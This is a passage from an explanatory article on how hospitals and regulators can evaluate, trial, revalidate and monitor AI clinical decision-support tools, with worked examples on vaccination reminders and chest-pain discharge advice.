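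The device rules may change too. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed looser classification for some devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). In September 2026, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that the reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act. Some of its members certify devices and so have a commercial interest.

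In the UK, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose. In October 2026, the regulator was still working on a framework better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Hospitals in England must also document and manage the clinical risks of the health IT systems they deploy, under the National Health Service standard DCB0160.

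### What a certificate shows about benefit

A certificate or clearance shows that the manufacturer has defined an intended use, analyzed the risks and convinced a certifier or regulator that the product performs acceptably. It usually also requires the manufacturer to report serious incidents.

Regulatory authorization doesn't necessarily show that patients do better. In the US, manufacturers obtain most clearances by showing that a device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The EU's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so evidence of accuracy can be enough for certification. The language model tool Prof. Valmed has a European certificate, but physicians who used it in a randomized trial were no more accurate than those in the control arm.

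### How much evidence to demand

One objection to requiring trials is that the model changes before they finish. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, calls a pre-launch study a "snapshot" of one version and one test population. It argues that these studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, and that monitoring after launch catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has an interest in cheaper approvals, but versions do change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the Kenyan trial began, and GPT-5 three weeks after enrollment ended.

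However, much of the delay in Kenya came after the trial. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks, but the paper appeared about 11 months after enrollment ended. A hospital that runs its own trial doesn't have to wait for publication.

Delay can also harm patients. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) complains that certifying software takes too long and costs too much, which may keep new products from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar point in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but also warns against rules that are either too strict or too lax.

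The Kenyan trial gives a rough idea of the harm a delay might cause. Its adjusted estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If the estimate is right, waiting a year would lead to about 500 avoidable failures in a clinic network with 100,000 visits a year. At the ends of the range, waiting would either lead to 1,300 avoidable failures or prevent 100. This favors using the tool in similar clinics, where it costs little, although the unadjusted result slightly favored care without it.

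The studies in Kenya and Nigeria found that usual care is often poor, which supporters of faster deployment can cite as a reason to deploy. Poor care leaves room for improvement but doesn't show that a tool will provide it. In Nigeria, the tool's advice hardly reduced the number of care plans with errors.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that good scores come from tests that leave out the most dangerous situations. In one study they cite, an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 visits in which the system was sufficiently confident. In the excluded cases, agreement was 87.0%. In another study they cite, researchers removed 80% of the information from simulated headache consultations, and the share in which a model recognized that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2%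 to 13.8%.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors are affiliated with the company Atman Labs. The authors are mainly concerned about software that decides how urgently patients need care with little or no clinician involvement, and they explicitly exclude tools for clinicians from that concern. Their case is therefore weaker for decision support, where a clinician can ask the missing question. They reply in part that clinicians adopted most of the harmful advice in the Kenyan safety review, though that review may overstate how often this happened.

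A better reason to demand studies of clinicians is that a more capable model does not reliably lead to better decisions. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians gained little from using a model that far outscored them. Angus and colleagues give a similar warning about accuracy on past data.

Tools can also be hard to withdraw. Staff get used to them, contracts can run for years, and once everyone has the tool, there is no comparison group to show that it isn't helping. Advocates of early deployment can reply that a hospital can agree on an end date and conditions for stopping before it signs, but this is convincing only if the hospital also collects data that could show the tool has failed.

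The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring can reveal that a tool has become slower or less accurate, but it is a poor substitute for a randomized comparison because it can't show whether the tool helps patients unless some patients or clinicians go without it.

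### Deploying while collecting evidence

A hospital can require more evidence for riskier tools and less for safer ones, as the FDA's discussion paper suggests. The FDA would rate a tool by how independently it acts and by what could happen if its output were wrong. Among tools that only give information, one that advises on using a mild steroid cream for poison ivy would rate low, and one that advises on adjusting insulin would rate high.

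The five kinds of clinical study in the FDA's paper resemble the stages of validation: tests on past patient data, silent running, simulations with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. Not every device would need a prospective study. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk requires, so a committee has to set its own thresholds.

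Another option is a randomized rollout. If a hospital has 40 nurse practitioners, it could give the antibiotic tool to 20 of them, chosen at random, and to the rest three months later. Detecting a rise in suitable prescriptions from 80% to 90% takes 196 patients per arm if patients are independent. If each nurse practitioner contributes 20 patients and the correlation between their prescriptions is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95 and the number rises to about 380. Each arm would have 400. Randomizing adds little work if the hospital already planned to introduce the tool in stages.

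In a standing trial, the hospital keeps a randomized control arm and replaces old versions of the tool with new ones in the other arm. Researchers compare each version with control patients from the same months, because the patients or ordinary care may have changed since the previous version. Researchers used similar trials to test several treatments during the covid-19 pandemic.

Suppose a hospital has 300 eligible patients a month and each version of the tool lasts four months. A trial of one version could then include 600 patients per arm, enough to study prescriptions. Detecting a fall in hospital admissions from 2% to 1.5% would require about 21,600 patients in total, which would take the hospital six years to enroll. Ten such hospitals could enroll that many in about seven months. Researchers could also pool several versions, but the average result might hide one harmful version.

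The US government is trying a different approach in a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, it lets companies collect real-world data without the usual pre-launch authorization. The data will be more informative about benefit if companies include a comparison group.

### When the model, prompt or screen changes

Suppose a hospital wants to run AI Consult on a current model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, instead of the GPT-4o release tested in Kenya. The trial's findings on alert quality and cost per patient would no longer apply. The new model would probably have more medical knowledge, but it might also write longer advice or recommend more tests.

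Some of the trial's findings would still be useful. Treatment rarely failed and officers did not fully follow most of the alerts, and a better model would not necessarily change either. Most alerts were already appropriate, so more accurate ones would not solve the problem of ignored advice, though a better model might also raise alerts about dangers that GPT-4o missed. Clinicians without the tool may also now have better chatbots on their phones, which would change the comparison.

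How much a hospital has to repeat depends on the change.

| What changed | What to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Accuracy test, silent run and a short study of clinicians, plus a randomized comparison for a high-risk tool | The errors, length and tone of the advice can all change |
| Prompt | Accuracy test, including a check for omissions | An instruction that prevents one kind of error can cause another |
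| Screen or alert rules | Study of clinicians or observation of live use | Clinicians may notice or ignore different advice |
| Record connection | Silent run | Data may be missing, late or in a new format |
| Users or patients | Accuracy test on the new patients and a study of the new users | Their questions, illnesses and ability to spot errors may differ |

Comparing only total scores can hide new severe errors. Suppose the old version of a tool makes a severe error in 30 of 1,000 test cases and the new version in 20. The new version might have corrected 25 of the old errors and introduced 15 others. The improvement could easily be due to chance. A physician should review the 15 new errors before the hospital switches.

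The supplier may also change the model without telling anyone. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. A hospital can ask the vendor to keep the model version fixed and give notice of any change. Innolitics proposes rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes. Each test case would need several runs to distinguish such a change from normal variation.

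US manufacturers of regulated devices can submit a predetermined change control plan, which specifies future changes and how the company will test them. A committee could ask for a similar plan for an unregulated tool.

### Monitoring after launch

The hospital should decide before launch what it will measure, who will look at the results and what would make it switch the tool off. A basic plan for the antibiotic tool could include:

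- delays, missing data and how often clinicians open the advice, checked automatically every day;
- a random sample of 100 outputs a month, reviewed by pharmacists who don't work for the vendor;
- every case in which a clinician rejected advice as unsafe, and every serious bleed or missed kidney infection;
- results by age, sex, ethnicity and kidney function, checked every few months.

CHAI suggests tracking the trend in safety-related rejections, since there is no accepted target for them. It also suggests investigating any difference in accuracy of more than about 5% to 10% between sites or patient groups. A small hospital will need to combine several months of data to detect such a difference.

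The committee can calculate how well a monthly review would detect a problem. Suppose the normal rate of harmful outputs is 2%, and the hospital reviews a sample of 100 outputs each month and investigates whenever it finds five or more harmful ones. False alarms would occur in about 5% of months. If the rate rose to 6%, the hospital would have a 72% chance of noticing in the first month and a 92% chance within two months. A very rare but deadly error could still go unnoticed, so the hospital also has to investigate individual injuries.

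When an update arrives, the hospital can give it to a random half of the clinicians for the first month. If prescribing gets worse in that half but not in the other, the update is the likely cause.

People disagree about who should do this work. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well but don't always do so. According to RAPS, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo argued at an FDA advisory meeting that local oversight probably matters most, because values often differ from place to place.

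The vendor can test the model more cheaply than each hospital can, but only the hospital can see what its clinicians prescribe and what happens to their patients. The contract should therefore require the vendor to share test results and incident reports from other customers, and the hospital should budget for its own reviews.

### A low-risk decision: vaccination reminders

Suppose a vendor offers a tool that reads patients' records, including scanned letters from other clinics, and reminds the clinician about overdue vaccinations. In the vendor's own test on 1,000 records, 95% of the reminders were right, but the vendor has since replaced the model. No study has measured whether more patients get vaccinated when clinicians use the tool.

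The worst likely errors are a missed reminder and an unnecessary repeat dose. Some vaccines are dangerous for pregnant women or people with weak immune systems, so the tool should not issue reminders for those vaccines to these patients. Clinicians have time to check the record. The FDA lists preventive care reminders among the functions that can fall outside device rules.

The committee could approve the tool conditionally. The hospital would first test the current version on 300 of its own records and run it silently for two weeks. If the results were good, it would switch the tool on for a random half of its clinicians for three months. The endpoint would be the share of overdue patients who get vaccinated. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 770 patients per arm, assuming a design effect of 2.

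The hospital would not need to wait for evidence of fewer infections, because earlier trials have shown that the vaccines work. If the vaccination rate did not rise, the hospital should switch the tool off, since needless alerts take up time and can make clinicians ignore important ones.

### A high-risk decision: sending patients with chest pain home

Suppose a vendor offers a tool that advises emergency physicians whether a patient with chest pain can safely go home. In the vendor's test, the tool agreed with cardiologists in 96% of 500 stored cases and missed none of the 25 heart attacks. Physicians in a before-and-after study said it saved time.

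The safety result rests on only 25 of the 500 patients, those who had heart attacks. The tool missed none of them, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 11%. The stored cases had complete records, whereas a live patient might not yet have had a second blood test. The physicians' opinions are not evidence that patients were safe after they went home.

The tool would still be a device under the FDA's guidance because the decision is urgent, so the committee should first ask whether the agency has authorized it. Authorization would not show whether physicians using the tool send home more or fewer patients who are having a heart attack.

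Suppose 1% of patients who go home under usual care have a heart attack within a month, and the hospital wants to rule out an increase to 1.5%. A non-inferiority trial would need about 6,200 patients per arm, before allowing for clustering. A hospital that sends home 4,000 such patients a year would need more than three years to enroll both arms, so it should join a trial with other hospitals.

Until then, the committee should refuse live use but could allow the tool to run silently, with a rule for disclosing a hidden warning about a patient who is about to go home. If chest pain care is already poor, for example because no senior physician works at night, the hospital should improve it without waiting for the trial. It could introduce an established chest pain score now, and the trial could compare the tool with that score.
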